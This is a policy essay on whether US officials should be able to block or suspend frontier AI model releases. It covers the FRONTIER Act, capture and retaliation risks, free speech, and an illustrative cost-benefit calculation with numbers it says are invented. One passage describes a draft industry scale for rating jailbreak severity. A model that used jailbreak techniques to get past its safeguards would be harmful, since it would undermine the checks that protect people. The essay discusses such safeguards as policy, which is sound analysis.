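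Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose that option when they publish a model's weights. A government that wants to prevent misuse of such a model has to act before publication. A foreign developer might publish an equally capable model six months later, but that delay could still give software companies time to repair the flaws that the model would find. Defences against a new pathogen would probably take longer to develop.

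Developers are also poor judges of their own launches. A company that has spent billions on a model and expects a rival to release one next week has a strong incentive to treat an unclear test result as a pass. It would also bear only part of the cost of a disaster, which could far exceed what the company is worth. Companies do sometimes stop themselves, as OpenAI did in September 2026, but a company that waits alone may lose customers to one that does not. A rule that applies to every developer removes most of that disadvantage, at least among companies it can be enforced against.

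### The case against it

The June order took Fable away from ordinary users and Mythos away from people who were using it to protect software. Anthropic warned in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the same standard would essentially halt new releases across the industry. A law can limit delay by letting a developer proceed if officials miss a deadline, as the FDA does with plans for drug trials. But if there are too few testers to finish in time, the public bears the risk.

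One objection to a veto is that the tests are immature. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. It is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, based on four criteria: how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique would have scored very low on the first criterion. Supporters of a veto can reply that waiting for mature tests means accepting an unknown risk, and that the power to block releases would give officials a reason to develop better tests. This is persuasive only if the law requires those officials to publish their methods.

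Large developers could capture an audit body, since they can afford long reviews, help write the tests, hire former officials and report a rival's faults. Rasser replies that the June episode was already a form of capture, because officials acted on one technology company's claim about another's product without any trusted process for checking it. He proposes creating a review agency by law, with safeguards against industry influence and remedies in proportion to the danger. An agency could still come to favour the companies it knows best, but it would leave a record for others to challenge.

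The power to stop a release could be misused for political ends. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company sought limits on the use of its models. In *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, Noble and McSherry (2026) consider the Pentagon's actions unconstitutional. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a new model before an election, or holding back a competitor of a company in which the president's family has invested.

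None of this shows that the June order was retaliation, and the center accepts that it may have been legitimate. To address the danger, it proposes a temporary power to block releases, with compulsory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic also supports a power to block if the process is transparent and based on technical facts. Since officials have already found a way to stop releases, a well-written emergency law could narrow their discretion. This argument is weaker for a law requiring approval for every release, because officials could then withhold approval from any developer at any launch.

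**Free speech.** The First Amendment makes it hard for the US government to require people to get permission before publishing. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, is unsure whether weights count as speech but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to justify a ban and to get a prompt decision from a court. Section 8 meets the first condition better than the second. Courts can at any time hear a claim that the section itself is unconstitutional, but they may not be able to hear a claim that a particular provisional order violates free speech. Londoño (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, considers limits on the government as urgent as limits on the companies.

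The value of blocking an American model depends on how far behind its foreign rivals are. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, a block protects nobody, and it may send customers abroad. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, was one of those that matched Fable in Anthropic's tests. But if no foreign model can do what Heron does, blocking Heron delays attackers until one can.

### When is a veto worth having?

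The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose developers release 1,000 models, of which ten are hazardous. Audits detect seven of the ten, but also wrongly flag 10% of the 990 safe models, or 99. Officials block all 106 flagged models. Each block costs $1 billion in lost benefits, and each hazardous model that nobody stops does $50 billion of harm on average.

If the law requires approval before release, every developer must wait for the audit, which costs $0.2 billion per model. Developers don't have to wait if officials can only suspend models after release, but officials then act in time on only half of the hazardous models that the audit detects.

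| Rule | Harm prevented | Cost of blocks | Cost of waiting | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | $350 billion | $106 billion | $200 billion | $44 billion |
| Suspension, if developers run the models themselves | $175 billion | $106 billion | None | $69 billion |
| Suspension, if developers have published the weights | None | Almost none | None | Almost none |

Suspension is the better rule for models that developers run themselves. It has almost no effect once a model's weights are published, because people keep their copies, so for those models only requiring approval before release helps.

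The general condition for approval is:

*p* × *d* × *H* > [*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*] × *D* + *W*

*p* is the share of models that are hazardous, *d* the share of hazards the audit detects, *H* the harm from a hazardous model, *f* the false alarm rate, *D* the cost of a block and *W* the cost of waiting. The left side is $0.35 billion per model and the right side is $0.306 billion.

Halving the false alarm rate would save about $50 billion, and doubling the cost of waiting would turn approval into a loss of $156 billion. Economists can estimate the cost of delay from sales and use, and testers can measure some error rates, but the amount of harm at stake is much less certain. If only one model in 1,000 were hazardous, approval would lose about $266 billion and suspension would lose money too. If a missed hazard cost $500 billion instead of $50 billion, approval would gain more than $3 trillion.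 People who disagree about a veto are therefore often disagreeing about the probability (*p*) and size (*H*) of a disaster.

*H* should include only the harm that a block would prevent. If attackers can already get the same help from another model, *H* is close to zero. This is why Anthropic's comparison with weaker models mattered so much in June.

Even if a veto power were worth having, most of its blocks would look like mistakes. In the example, only seven of the 106 blocked models are hazardous, so officials would be wrong about 14 times out of 15. A block would still be justified on average, because it costs $1 billion and has a 6.6% chance of preventing $50 billion in harm, which is worth $3.3 billion. But developers and their customers would see a long run of false alarms, and Congress might take the power away before it had prevented any harm.

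### The auditor or a government official?

A private auditor would know the evidence best but would be a poor choice to hold a veto, because Larkfield pays the auditor and could lose billions if Heron were blocked. Courts might also object to a private firm using government power, as three accountants have argued about the accounting oversight board.

An official can weigh what hospitals or software companies would lose if Heron disappeared, consult classified evidence and answer to Congress. But the Secretary of Commerce must also promote American business and can be dismissed by the president at any time, so the Secretary might be too lenient with a favoured company or too harsh with a disfavoured one.

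The FRONTIER Act sensibly has a licensed IVO refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary, who decides whether to issue an order. But it doesn't tie that decision closely enough to the referral. The Secretary could ignore a referral without explanation, or issue an order when no auditor had found anything wrong. Congress could require the Secretary to give it written reasons for rejecting a referral. It could also make any order issued without a referral expire after two weeks unless an IVO or CAISI confirmed the danger.

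The Secretary would need staff who can check an auditor's evidence. Otherwise, the Secretary would have to accept or reject each referral without knowing whether the evidence is sound. In *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, King notes that the June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI and urges Congress to invest heavily in the centre.
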